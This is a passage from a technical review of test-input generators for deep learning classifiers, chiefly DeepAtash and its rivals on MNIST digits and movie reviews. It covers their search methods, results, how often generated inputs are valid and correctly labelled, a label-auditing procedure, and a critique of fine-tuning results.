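If the classifier gives a 5 a confidence of 0.55 for "5" and 0.40 for "3", the margin is 0.15. If a change to the stroke moves these to 0.30 and 0.60, the margin is −0.30, and a negative margin means the classifier gets the input wrong. The search aims to lower the margin, so it can make progress while the answer is still correct. The formula always treats the seed's label as the right class, so the margin also falls if the changes turn a 5 into something people would read as a 3.

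The score for diversity is the distance from an input to the nearest other input in the archive *A*:

*v*(*x*) = min dist(*x*, *y*), over all *y* in *A* other than *x*.

The search tries to make the distance from a new input to the nearest archived input large. This distance is a better choice here than the average distance to the archive, because a near copy of one archived digit could still be far from the archive on average.

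Zohdinasab and colleagues tried three ways to measure the distance between two inputs. The simplest compares the inputs themselves, using pixel differences for digits and the number of single-character edits for reviews. For images, this can exaggerate small changes, because a digit shifted sideways by one pixel keeps its shape but differs in many pixels.

A latent distance instead measures the distance between two lists of numbers that summarize the inputs. For digits, a variational autoencoder (VAE) produces these lists. A VAE is a network trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. The space of these lists is its latent space. For reviews, the Doc2Vec model turns each text into a list of numbers.

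The last option compares explanations of the classifier's answers. DeepAtash uses Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each pixel or word contributed to an answer, then measures the distance between the resulting heatmaps. Two digits count as different if the classifier relied on different parts of them. Calculating heatmaps leaves the search less time for new candidates and requires access to the network's internals, while the rest of DeepAtash needs only the classifier's confidences.

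### Selecting on one score or on three

In the single-objective version of DeepAtash, a genetic algorithm selects the next population only by distance to the target. The margin and the diversity score matter only as tie-breakers in the archive. Once a candidate is in the target cell, its distance cannot improve, so selection no longer guides the search within the cell, and it finds failures there by chance.

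The multi-objective version uses NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for problems whose goals conflict. It compares candidates on each score separately rather than adding the scores together. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose three digits have equal diversity. Digit A is in the target cell with a margin of 0.2, digit B is one cell away with a margin of −0.4, and digit C is two cells away with a margin of 0.3. A dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is nearer to the target but only B is a failure.

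NSGA-II selects the candidates that no other candidate dominates, then the undominated ones among the rest, and continues until it has 100. If the last group is too big to fit, it takes the candidates whose scores differ most from those of the others. This keeps digit B in the population, and a later change may move it into the cell. But a digit ten cells away can also stay in the population only because it is very unusual, so part of the population may be far from the target.

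### Results on digits and reviews

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested all six combinations of selection method and distance measure on each task's nine target cells, which were dark (failure-prone), grey (usually handled correctly) or white (empty). Each combination had ten one-hour runs per target. The table gives the average number of failing inputs per run for four of the six combinations.

| Selection | Diversity measure | Digits, in target cell | Digits, in or beside it | Reviews, in target cell | Reviews, in or beside it |
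|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Input | 17.4 | 34.7 | 13.1 | 16.7 |
| Genetic algorithm | Latent | 17.2 | 33.6 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| NSGA-II | Input | 6.9 | 29.3 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| NSGA-II | Latent | 16.0 | 41.0 | 19.5 | 26.8 |

The two versions with heatmaps did worse on digits, with about 3 failing inputs in the target cell. On reviews they had about 11. (The paper prints an average of 13.7 for one of these, which repeats a figure from another column. Its nine targets average 10.7.)

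Zohdinasab and colleagues chose NSGA-II with latent distance as the best configuration. It clearly did best on reviews. On digits, it did better than the genetic algorithm only in the cells beside the target, not in the target cell itself. In dark digit cells, where most inputs fail anyway, the genetic algorithm with latent distance averaged 29.3 failures on target, against 21.2 for NSGA-II. In grey cells it averaged 8.7, against 13.3 for NSGA-II. These results would fit the idea that a search needs to pursue failure explicitly only where failures are scarce, but the genetic algorithm with pixel distance did better than both in the grey cells, averaging 17.1. The pattern could easily be chance, since there were three cells of each type.

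The baseline was DeepHyperion, which explores the whole map. According to Zohdinasab and colleagues, it repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, changes the input there, and finds the cell where the new input belongs. The new input goes into that cell if the cell is empty or if the new input is closer to failure than the one already there. DeepHyperion and DeepAtash had the same seeds, input models, mutations and time, so the difference in results comes from the search. The table gives the average number of failing inputs in the target cell, with DeepAtash in its best configuration.

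| Target | Digit features | DeepAtash | DeepHyperion | Review features | DeepAtash | DeepHyperion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Moves, luminosity | 46.8 | 2.3 | Negative, positive | 33.4 | 1.6 |
| Dark | Moves, orientation | 1.2 | 2.4 | Negative, verbs | 14.6 | 4.5 |
| Dark | Orientation, luminosity | 15.6 | 2.7 | Positive, verbs | 32.0 | 1.1 |
| Grey | Moves, luminosity | 28.4 | 3.7 | Negative, positive | 8.3 | 1.0 |
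| Grey | Moves, orientation | 4.7 | 1.1 | Negative, verbs | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Grey | Orientation, luminosity | 6.8 | 0.1 | Positive, verbs | 37.6 | 5.2 |
| White | Moves, luminosity | 10.4 | 0 | Negative, positive | 29.2 | 0 |
| White | Moves, orientation | 1.7 | 0 | Negative, verbs | 3.6 | 0 |
| White | Orientation, luminosity | 28.0 | 0 | Positive, verbs | 3.5 | 0 |
| Average | | 16.0 | 1.4 | | 19.5 | 1.7 |

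On average, DeepAtash found about 12 times as many failures in the target cell. The paper's headline figure of "up to 29×" appears to come from the dark target for positive words and verbs (32.0 against 1.1). In another table, the dark and grey results for that pair are swapped, which would make the ratio 34. The ratio for the grey target for orientation and luminosity is 68. The averages are a better guide than these ratios, which are not very informative because their denominators are so close to zero.

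The averages also favour DeepAtash somewhat because of how Zohdinasab and colleagues chose the targets. In earlier runs, DeepHyperion had left the white targets empty, so it was almost certain to score zero there, and it had produced fewer inputs than average in the dark and grey ones. Without the white targets, DeepAtash averages 17.3 against DeepHyperion's 2.1 for digits and 23.2 against 2.5 for reviews, or about eight and nine times as many. A large advantage is to be expected, because DeepAtash spends its hour on a single cell while DeepHyperion spreads its hour over the whole map.

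To compare diversity, the researchers plotted all the generated inputs in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together. They grouped the points into clusters and measured the share of clusters that each tool's inputs reached. For inputs in the target cell, DeepAtash reached 55% of the clusters for digits and 70% for reviews, against 10% and 6% for DeepHyperion. This measure partly reflects how many inputs each tool generated in the cell, since 16 inputs can reach more clusters than one or two can. The researchers also set t-SNE's perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, to 0.1 after looking at plots with different values, although perplexity by definition cannot be less than 1. A fairer comparison would draw equal numbers of inputs from each tool and measure the distances between them directly.

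### Where the search struggled

For the dark target on the moves and orientation features, DeepAtash averaged 1.2 failing inputs in the target cell and DeepHyperion averaged 2.4, although the paper states that DeepAtash did better on every target. DeepAtash also did poorly on the other two targets for this pair of features, averaging 4.7 and 1.7 failing inputs.

For the dark target, DeepAtash found 55.3 failures in or beside the cell. If these had been spread evenly over the five cells, about 11 would have been in the target. The target can be reached, since the genetic algorithm with latent distance put 10.2 failures in it. The trade-offs that NSGA-II accepts may explain the shortfall, and the rounding in the distance score could add to it. Since a run takes only an hour, a developer could run both versions and combine their archives. Otherwise, a repair for this cell would rely almost entirely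 on examples from the cells next to it.

Time is a bigger constraint for driving software, where each test needs a slow simulation. *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) adds a surrogate model to the search and reports up to 60 times as many targeted failures as the baseline.

### CIT4DNN: aiming at rarity

DeepAtash needs a hand-written input model, such as a set of control points, and nobody has one for photographs of dogs. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest replacing the input model with a generative network, which learns from data how to produce realistic inputs. Several newer generators already use such networks, but they differ in what kinds of inputs a developer can request.

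CIT4DNN, by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), generates images with a VAE. For MNIST, the VAE's latent space has nine dimensions, so nine numbers describe each digit. CIT4DNN divides each dimension into 20 intervals of equal probability and chooses points so that, for any three dimensions, every possible combination of intervals occurs at least once. The VAE then turns each point into an image. There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine dimensions, so there are at most 84 × 20³ = 672,000 combinations to cover. Each image covers 84 of them, and 14,658 images are enough to cover them all.

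The developer can also choose how rare the images should be. In the VAE's latent space, most of the probability lies within a certain range of distances from the centre, and points much nearer or farther away are rare. CIT4DNN picks points only from a band of distances with the requested rarity. In one two-dimensional example, the distance must be between 2.898 and 3.255. If a sampled point is too close to the centre, a constraint solver moves it to a valid position in the same intervals, such as (−0.2, 3), whose distance is 3.007.

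CIT4DNN is much faster than drawing random points and discarding most of them. Random sampling for digits from the rarest band, which holds about 0.01% of the probability, drew 1.5 billion points in an hour, kept 158,000 and still missed 12% of the combinations. CIT4DNN covered all of them with 16,100 images in 74 seconds.

Dola and colleagues counted a fault whenever two networks trained on the same data gave different answers, and they found more faults among rare digits than common ones. For MNIST, the fault rate rose from 5% of images in the normal range to 20% in the rarest band. For house numbers in street photographs it rose from 19% to 25%, but for a steering task it stayed at 6%. If two networks disagree about a readable digit, at least one of them is wrong, but it may not be the one the developer wants to repair, so a fault is not always a failing input for that network. Images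 from the rarest band may also be harder for people to read, which would raise the fault rate even if the networks had no new weakness.

CIT4DNN cannot target a chosen combination of features. Its latent dimensions are unnamed, and a rare digit may be rare because of its slant, its boldness or something else. It does not search for failures either. But it is fast enough that a developer might instead generate many images and discard those outside the target cell. Dola and colleagues estimate that 25 repetitions would take an hour. Together, the normal range and the rarest band would then yield about 770,000 images, or 77,000 per digit. If each digit's images were spread evenly over 625 cells, each cell would have about 123 images. With 13% faults, that would be about 16 faults per cell, as many as DeepAtash averaged for digits. This is optimistic, because the images would not be spread evenly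 and a developer wants the cells that few of them reach. The images also come without labels. Still, neither group compared generating and filtering with a targeted search, and the comparison would take little compute.

### Detect: finding the features that matter to the classifier

Chen and colleagues also use Detect, their StyleGAN system for discovering features, to generate test inputs. Detect starts from a random generated image and looks for the channels that the classifier is most sensitive to, averaging over ten slightly altered copies of the image because a single estimate is noisy. This takes about 6 seconds if Detect has access to the classifier's internals. Without access, it tries every channel in turn, which takes about 140 seconds and finds less influential channels.

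Detect then shifts each of these channels in the direction that lowers the classifier's raw score for the class in question. The vision-language model judges the relevance of only those features whose change lowers the score by more than 40%. For relevant features, Detect adjusts the size of the shift until it finds a small change that just flips the classifier's answer. The vision-language model then labels the new image, because the change can also alter the correct answer, for example by removing someone's glasses.

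Chen and colleagues compared Detect with Mimicry, an older StyleGAN generator that blends the latent descriptions of two images. When the task was to classify faces as with or without glasses, Detect took 1.3 seconds per image and Mimicry took 97. Detect's images were also more similar to the originals, scoring 0.73 against Mimicry's 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical structure. In car detection, Mimicry got closer to the point where the classifier's answer changes.

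A developer cannot ask Detect for a combination of features, such as glasses in poor light. The classifier's sensitivity determines which channels Detect changes, and Detect is not designed to change two together. For features that should not matter, Detect counts a large drop in the classifier's score as a failure even if the answer is still right, so some of Detect's output would not be failure-inducing inputs. A developer could perhaps set two channels by hand and let Detect vary the rest, but Chen and colleagues did not try this, and the overlap between channels might change the chosen features again.

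### HyNeA: aiming at a wrong answer

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which generates test images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. HyNeA leaves the diffusion model unchanged and attaches a second network that alters its internal calculations. It trains this second network from scratch for each test image. In each training round, it generates an image, checks the classifier's answer, and works backwards through both networks to find adjustments to the second network that would bring the answer closer to a chosen wrong class.

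For a classifier, training minimises the sum

*L* = ‖*X*′ − *X*‖ + CE(*ŷ*, *t*).

The first term is the pixel distance between the new image *X*′ and the original generated image *X*. The second is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output *ŷ* and the wrong class *t*, which shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in *t*. Minimising both gives an image that looks much like the original but is classified as *t*.

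On ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every image HyNeA generated changed the classifier's answer, and never to a class outside the intended pair. GIFTbench, a generator that adds noise to a diffusion model's latent description, also changed the answer every time, but in 75% to 84% of cases it changed to a class outside the intended pair. HyNeA needed about 25 or fewer classifier evaluations per image, against roughly 2,500 for Mimicry. Each evaluation is slow, however, because the calculation has to run back through the whole diffusion process. An ImageNet image took 64 to 98 seconds on average, and a face took 221.

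A change in the classifier's answer is a failure only if the original label still holds. When Weissl and colleagues showed HyNeA's ImageNet images to 20 people, 79% of the judgements were that the original object was still there, compared with 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. The study was small and used only two HyNeA images per class. If the 79% figure holds, about a fifth of HyNeA's output is doubtful as training data unless someone checks it first.

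HyNeA can aim at a particular mistake, such as taking one kind of shark for another, but not at a combination of features. Its design would let a developer add a term to the sum for the distance to a target cell, provided that the feature formulas are smooth enough for the calculation to run backwards through them. The count of pixels brighter than 127 would need a gradual version, because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on it. Weissl and colleagues did not test such a term, and they leave open whether training on HyNeA's images improves a classifier.

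| Generator | What it needs | What the developer can choose | Does it search for failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAtash | Input model, feature formulas, labelled seeds | A cell of the feature map | Yes |
| DeepHyperion | Input model, feature formulas, labelled seeds | The axes of the map | Yes, across the map |
| CIT4DNN | A VAE trained on similar data | How rare the inputs are | No |
| Detect | StyleGAN and a vision-language model | The class or attribute to test | Yes, one channel at a time |
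| HyNeA | A diffusion model, access to the classifier's internals | The wrong answer | Yes |

Weissl and colleagues argue that digits are too simple to test modern systems. That objection applies to DeepAtash, the only generator in the table that can target a chosen cell, because both of its tasks have convenient input models. For photographs, the closest substitute is to describe the features in words to an image editor. The editor that Mozumder and colleagues used can turn the vehicle ahead into a green truck. The editor does not search for failures, so the developer has to run each edited scene through the model and keep those the model gets wrong. They measured a failure rate of 25.5% for green trucks, so each failure takes about four edits, which is few enough to manage without a search. In a cell where the model fails once in a hundred times, each failure would take about 100 edits.

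## Checking that generated inputs are valid and correctly labelled

DeepAtash labels every variant of a seed with the seed's own label. If the changes have turned a 5 into a 3 and the classifier outputs "3", DeepAtash records a failure even though the classifier is right. The search favours such inputs because they have a low margin.

The better the classifier, the larger the share of reported failures that are false. Suppose a search tries 1,000 variants of 5s, and 20 of them have become other digits. The classifier identifies these 20 correctly, but they count as failures because they are still labelled 5. If it misclassifies 1% of the other 980, the search reports about 30 failures, of which two thirds are false. If it misclassifies 10%, the search reports 118, of which 17% are false. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*,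 cite a similar result from an earlier experiment of theirs, in which failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the generator was run against a good classifier than against a poor one.

An input is valid if a person can confidently assign it a label from the task's list. For a digit classifier, a scribble is invalid. A 5 that has been changed into a clear 3 is valid, but it is wrongly labelled if its label is still 5. A valid input need not look realistic, since an edited photograph of a dog can look unnatural and still obviously show a dog.

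Fine-tuning on an image of a 3 labelled "5" trains the classifier to make a mistake it did not make before. Every digit seed in the DeepAtash experiments was a 5 and every review seed was positive, so all label errors push the classifier towards "5" or "positive", whereas random errors would partly cancel out. Invalid inputs probably do less direct harm, because users rarely send scribbles, but they inflate the count of failures and take up space in the training data.

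This damage may not show up on the generated test set, because that set comes from the same search and contains the same kinds of label error. If 7% of its labels are wrong, a classifier that reads every digit correctly scores 93%, while one that has learned the errors scores higher. The accuracy of at least 97% after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right.

### What DeepAtash's safeguards can miss

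DeepAtash keeps each generated digit within a pixel distance of 2 from its original seed. This stops small changes from adding up without limit, which Riccio and Tonella warn can happen in some generators that alter pixels directly. But the distance measures only how much of the image has changed, not where. A change equivalent to three pixels switching from black to white could close the gap at the lower left of a 5 and make it look like a 6. Spread along the whole stroke, the same change would hardly be visible. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, also object that simple distance measures often fail to capture human perception. The limit also doesn't help if the seed was already hard to read.

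For reviews, the limit of five on the change in sentiment words counts positive and negative words alike. DeepAtash may therefore duplicate a critical sentence with four negative words, which could make a short, mildly positive review negative. It may also replace a word with a synonym for the wrong sense of that word. Zohdinasab and colleagues wrote a second check, on the proportion of positive to negative words, that might catch the duplicated sentence, but they left it off because they considered the limit sufficient.

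They also inspected some generated inputs by hand and found that all were valid and had kept their labels, but they do not say how many they inspected. The Wilson interval for the share of invalid or mislabelled inputs would extend to 16% if they inspected 20, and to 4% if they inspected 100. They also do not say whether the classifier got all the inspected inputs wrong. If it got some right, that share could be much higher among the failures, as in the example of the 1,000 variants.

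### How often generated inputs keep their labels

Riccio and Tonella, two of the three DeepAtash researchers, had already tested this assumption on other generators. They ran five generators until each had produced 100 failing inputs for MNIST and 100 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The four that could handle photographs of objects also produced 20 each for ImageNet. The expected label was always "5" for digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. They recruited 220 people online, and two people classified each image. For digits, people could choose one of the ten classes or say that the image did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella dropped images when the two people disagreed about validity.

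| Generator | What it changes | MNIST: valid / label kept | SVHN: valid / label kept | ImageNet: valid / label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent description | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative network | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
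| DeepJanus | Control points of the outline | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

The second figure in each pair is a percentage of the valid images only. Both figures matter. For example, 90% of Sinvad's house-number images looked like house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5.

DeepJanus is the method most similar to DeepAtash, since it also moves control points on a digit's outline. On MNIST, about 7% of its valid images no longer showed a 5. The sample had fewer than 100 images, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 14%. DeepJanus has a different search goal, and Riccio and Tonella ran it against a different classifier, so the 7% is not an estimate for DeepAtash. It is still a good reason not to assume that DeepAtash's rate is zero. On SVHN, the outline method turned colour photographs into black-and-white shapes. Of 100 generated failures, people disagreed about the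 validity of 24 and rejected 30, and only about 4 of the remaining 46 had kept their label.

### Automatic validators

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses a VAE trained on the classifier's training data and measures how well the VAE can rebuild a new image. A poor reconstruction suggests the image is unlike the training data, so the validator rejects it. On average, 84% of the generated images passed, and the validators' results matched human judgements 78% of the time.

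That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because most of the images were valid. People judged 95 images invalid. SelfOracle rejected 29 of them, all house numbers generated by DeepJanus. But it rejected 75 of the 76 DeepJanus house numbers, including 46 that people considered valid. It rejected none of the 65 invalid images from the other four generators, while DAIV rejected ten. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image.

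Wrongly rejecting valid inputs is a particular problem for this kind of repair. Such a validator rejects images that differ from the training data, and a target cell holds combinations that were rare in that data. A strict threshold could therefore remove the inputs the developer wants. Neither validator checks labels, so a clear 3 labelled "5" passes easily.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, a system that compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures. A small classifier learns from human judgements which alterations are acceptable. When the classifier's confidence is low, HiL-TV passes the pair to a person and later retrains on the answer. On power-grid images with added fog, rain or snow and on a public dataset, its average accuracy was 97%, at least 12.9 points higher than that of two methods that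 use a single measure. However, people had to judge at least a quarter of the images in advance for that comparison. The method suits a large set better than a few hundred digits.

### Newer generators have the same problem

GIFTbench uses the same margin as DeepAtash but changes the latent description of a generative network. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) tested it with three kinds of network and had 364 people judge the failures, with two people judging each image. The table gives the share of failures that both people considered valid and that had kept their label, for the larger of two step sizes.

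| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

A generative adversarial network (GAN), such as StyleGAN, learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. In 11 of the 15 cases, fewer than half of the failures were usable. Diffusion models did best on CIFAR-10 and produced the most usable images of pizzas and teddy bears, but did worst on both digit tasks. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps reduced validity or label preservation, so smaller steps can't be relied on to improve either.

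HyNeA's images did better in the ratings by Weissl and colleagues. They kept the original object in 79% of judgements and scored 0.75 for realism on a scale from 0 to 1, against realism scores of 0.44 for GIFTbench and 0.39 for Mimicry. Raters were unsure about the object in 2.5% of cases, against 7.5% for each of the other two. But agreement between raters was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), and the GIFTbench figures come from only four images. Raters were also asked whether a named object was present, which is an easier test for an image to pass than asking raters what they see.

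*DILLEMA* (2025) reports a much lower error rate for images edited with a diffusion model. Of 300 ImageNet images, 1 no longer matched its label after editing. The 300 came from all generated images, so the rate could be higher among those the classifier got wrong. In edited driving scenes, people judged that pedestrians were still there in 11 of 13 cases (84.6%).

Some generators can raise validity by making images more ordinary. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, study truncation in StyleGAN, which moves an image's latent description *w* towards the average description *w̄*:

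*w*′ = *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*).

Truncation pulls generated images towards the average. Setting *ψ* = 1 leaves them unchanged, and smaller values make them more typical. Human annotators judged MNIST images that had already passed an automatic screen. They accepted 11 of 25 without truncation and 20 of 25 at *ψ* = 0.6, although the accepted images were less varied with truncation. Making images more typical is a drawback for this kind of repair, because the developer wants an unusual combination of features.

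Counting every changed prediction as a failure is still common. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does this and reports at least one failure for every seed. It also measures how far the new inputs are from their seeds, but as with DeepAtash's pixel limit, a small distance does not guarantee that the seed's label is still correct.

### Auditing the labels

No single study sets out a full procedure for developers, but the following one draws on the methods above.

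1. **Filter automatically.** Use a validator with a lenient threshold to remove obvious rubbish, and first compare it with human judgements. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) did this to choose a checker for unsafe images. Two people independently labelled 400 random images and settled their disagreements by discussion. The three checkers agreed with the result on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images, so an untested checker would have been a gamble.
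2. **Draw a random sample.** Take it from the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, before dividing them into training and test data. If some target cells matter more than others, sample each cell separately.
3. **Label it blind.** Two people work independently, without seeing the seed's label or the classifier's answer. They choose from all the classes, "none of these" and "can't tell". Mix in real images of other classes, or they will soon notice that nearly everything is a 5. *CNS-Bench* (2025) instead shows people the expected class and offers a middle answer for images that seem to fit it. That is useful for finding borderline images, but knowing the expected class may influence the answer.
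4. **Apply a rejection rule to each input.** Keep an input as a failure if both people choose the seed's label. If both choose the classifier's answer, the classifier was right and the input is not a failure. If both choose some third class, the input is a real failure and needs a new label. Discard the rest.
5. **Decide about the whole set.** Choose the highest acceptable error rate before looking at the sample. If the upper end of the confidence interval is below it, accept the set. Otherwise, label every input or generate a new set with stricter limits.

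Suppose a developer has 2,000 generated failures and finds 6 wrong labels in a random sample of 100. The Wilson interval, with the same formula as before and a plus sign before the square root for the upper end, is

[0.06 + 0.019 ± 1.96 × √(0.000564 + 0.000096)] / 1.038,

or roughly 3% to 12%. The whole set could therefore contain anywhere from about 56 to 250 wrong labels. Correcting the six in the sample would leave nearly all of them in place. With 24 errors in a sample of 400, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 4% to 9%. If the developer will accept at most 5%, a sample of 100 passes only with no errors at all, because even one error puts the upper end at 5.4%.

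The developer wants the error rate of this particular set of generated inputs, and a random sample estimates it even though many of the inputs descend from the same seeds. The estimate does not apply to the next run of the generator or to another target cell.

The generated test set is worth checking in full, because every wrong label in it distorts the measured accuracy. For digits, labelling everything is probably simplest. DeepAtash's best configuration averaged 41 failing digits per run, or about 3,700 over all 90 runs. If two people each labelled all of them at five seconds per image, each would need about five hours. The roughly 2,400 failing reviews would take each person about 40 hours at a minute per review, so it makes more sense to check only a sample of the reviews in the training half.

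## Fine-tuning on the generated inputs, and what the results show

Once the labels have been checked, the simplest repair would be to train the classifier on the generated failures until it gets them right. It would probably learn them quickly but also start to misclassify digits it used to classify correctly.

### Why a classifier forgets

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. The gradient ∇*L* lists how strongly each parameter affects the loss, and each training step moves the parameters against it. If the network takes a step on a generated input *g*, the loss on some other input *x* changes by about

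Δ*L*(*x*) ≈ −*η* ∇*L*(*x*) · ∇*L*(*g*),

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If both inputs need similar parameter changes, the product of the gradients is positive and *x* benefits from the step. If they need opposite changes, the loss on *x* rises. A step that makes the network readier to see a thin, slanted shape as a 5 can therefore help other 5s and harm thin, slanted 3s. If the training data contain only generated 5s, no 3 ever pushes back. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting.

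Mixing in the original training data supplies the missing push. When the loss on an old input starts to rise, its gradient usually grows, and the next steps that include it undo some of the damage. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the mix as

*p*_train = (1 − *ρ*) *p*_gen + *ρ* *p*_orig,

so *ρ* is the share of training examples that come from the original data. They trained driving models on simulated scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind another vehicle. The mix included recordings of real driving, to help the models keep their existing abilities. One model scored 0.390 for avoiding collisions before this training and 0.765 after it.

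Forgetting is not always severe. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes an image classifier that stayed noticeably accurate after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on only adversarial examples with wrong labels. If those labels matched what the network already predicted, training had little to change. The failures from DeepAtash have labels that differ from the network's predictions, so training on them should change its parameters more.

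### The DeepAtash experiment

For each pair of features, Zohdinasab and colleagues split in half the failures that DeepAtash had generated in or beside the target cells. They added one half to the complete original training set and continued training on the combined set. The other half became the generated test set.

Zohdinasab and colleagues fine-tuned the digit classifier for six epochs, after its original 12, at the same learning rate of 0.001. They fine-tuned the review classifier for five epochs, after its original ten, at a rate of 0.0001. They repeated the fine-tuning ten times for each run of DeepAtash on each target cell.

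| Task | Feature pair | Original test set, before | Original test set, after | Generated test set, before | Generated test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Moves, luminosity | 99.11% | 99.23% | 0% | 99.92% |
| Digits | Moves, orientation | 99.11% | 99.24% | 0% | 99.65% |
| Digits | Orientation, luminosity | 99.11% | 99.23% | 0% | 99.02% |
| Reviews | Negative, positive words | 88.19% | 89.58% | 0% | 98.36% |
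| Reviews | Negative words, verbs | 88.19% | 89.56% | 0% | 99.47% |
| Reviews | Positive words, verbs | 88.19% | 89.56% | 0% | 97.35% |

On the original test sets, this is a net gain of 12 or 13 correct answers among 10,000 digits and about 345 among 25,000 reviews. All the improvements were statistically significant. The gain on the original test sets surprised Zohdinasab and colleagues, who suggest that training on under-represented combinations may have helped the classifiers generalise. They report no sign of regressions. Zohdinasab repeats the table and the explanation in her thesis, and reports that fine-tuning also improved a driving system "with no significant regressions".

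The number of generated inputs used in each fine-tuning is unclear. If each used the output of a single run, the training half contained about 20 digits or 13 reviews on average. If Zohdinasab and colleagues pooled all the runs for a feature pair, it contained roughly 500 to 670 digits or 280 to 480 reviews. The original training sets have 60,000 digits and 25,000 reviews, so the generated inputs were at most about 2% of the mix and possibly less than 0.1%.

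### What the rise from 0% measures

The paper raises none of the following objections to its fine-tuning results. They follow from the design of the experiment.

The classifier starts at 0% because DeepAtash deletes every input it gets right, so the starting score doesn't measure how hard the inputs are. A second network with the same design and training data but a different random start would probably get many of them right, because the search targeted the weak spots of one particular network. That second network's score is the proper baseline for the 97% to 99%, but nobody has measured it. If it were 60%, the repair would still be worth having, but it would achieve much less than a rise from zero suggests.

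The training and test halves also come from the same searches. If *k* of the generated inputs descend from the same seed and the split is random, the chance that one of them in the test half has at least one sibling in the training half is about 1 − (1/2)^(*k*−1), which is 50% for two variants and 94% for five. High accuracy on the test half may then mean only that the classifier recognises near copies of its training inputs. Splitting by seed avoids this by keeping all variants of one original digit in the same half.

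More seriously, every generated digit is a 5 and every generated review is positive. A network that answered "5" for anything thin and slanted would score 100% on the generated test set. Luo and colleagues guard against this with paired control scenes, identical except that no pedestrian appears. When they removed the control scenes from the training data, the collision-free rate rose to 0.944 because the model had learned to brake indiscriminately. Zohdinasab and colleagues had no such controls. The original test set offers some protection, but it may contain hardly any thin, slanted 3s that would reveal the error, because the target cells were chosen to be sparsely filled.

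The small number of generated inputs also suggests that many of the failures lay just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any further training would have corrected some of them. If only about 20 generated digits were mixed with 60,000 others, the network was trained on each generated digit just six times during fine-tuning. That is unlikely to be enough for it to learn a new region of the feature map.

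Still, retraining on generated inputs does not always raise accuracy on a generated test set. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) retrained models on selected adversarial inputs and tested them on a random 10% of each generated set. Accuracy rose in most cases but fell in some.

### Where the gain on the original test set could come from

Zohdinasab and colleagues ran no control in which the classifiers trained for the extra epochs without the generated inputs. The digit network trained for 18 epochs instead of 12, and the extra epochs alone might well have raised its accuracy by a tenth of a point. For the reviews, the original training used early stopping, which ends training when results on held-out data stop improving, so more epochs at the old learning rate probably would not have helped. But the new learning rate was lower, and smaller steps late in training often improve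 a network that has stopped improving with larger ones.

The gains are also almost identical across feature pairs, differing by only 0.01 points for digits (one image) and 0.02 points for reviews (five reviews). The generated inputs had different features for each pair, and DeepAtash found about 40% fewer reviews for negative words and verbs than for either of the other pairs. If these inputs caused the improvement, the gains would probably differ more between pairs, whereas extra training would have the same effect for all of them. This suggests that extra training caused the gains, but hard examples of any kind might conceivably help by the same amount.

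Some of the gain may be leakage from the test set, because the seeds came from it. Fine-tuning on a variant of a misread test image, with the right label, is close to training on the test image itself. The network probably misread about seven of the digit seeds before fine-tuning, and learning those seven would account for more than half of the net gain of 12 or 13. For the reviews, the possible effect of leakage depends on whether Zohdinasab and colleagues pooled the runs. If they did, the training half contained variants of up to several hundred test reviews, which is about the size of the gain. If they used one run at a time, leakage from 13 reviews could explain very little of it. Recomputing the original test accuracy without the seeds would take minutes and would settle how much of the gain is leakage.

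The generated reviews were all positive, so fine-tuning on them made the classifier more likely to predict "positive". If it had been calling too many reviews negative, this shift would raise its accuracy without teaching it anything about verbs or sentiment words. Separate accuracies for positive and negative reviews would show whether this happened.

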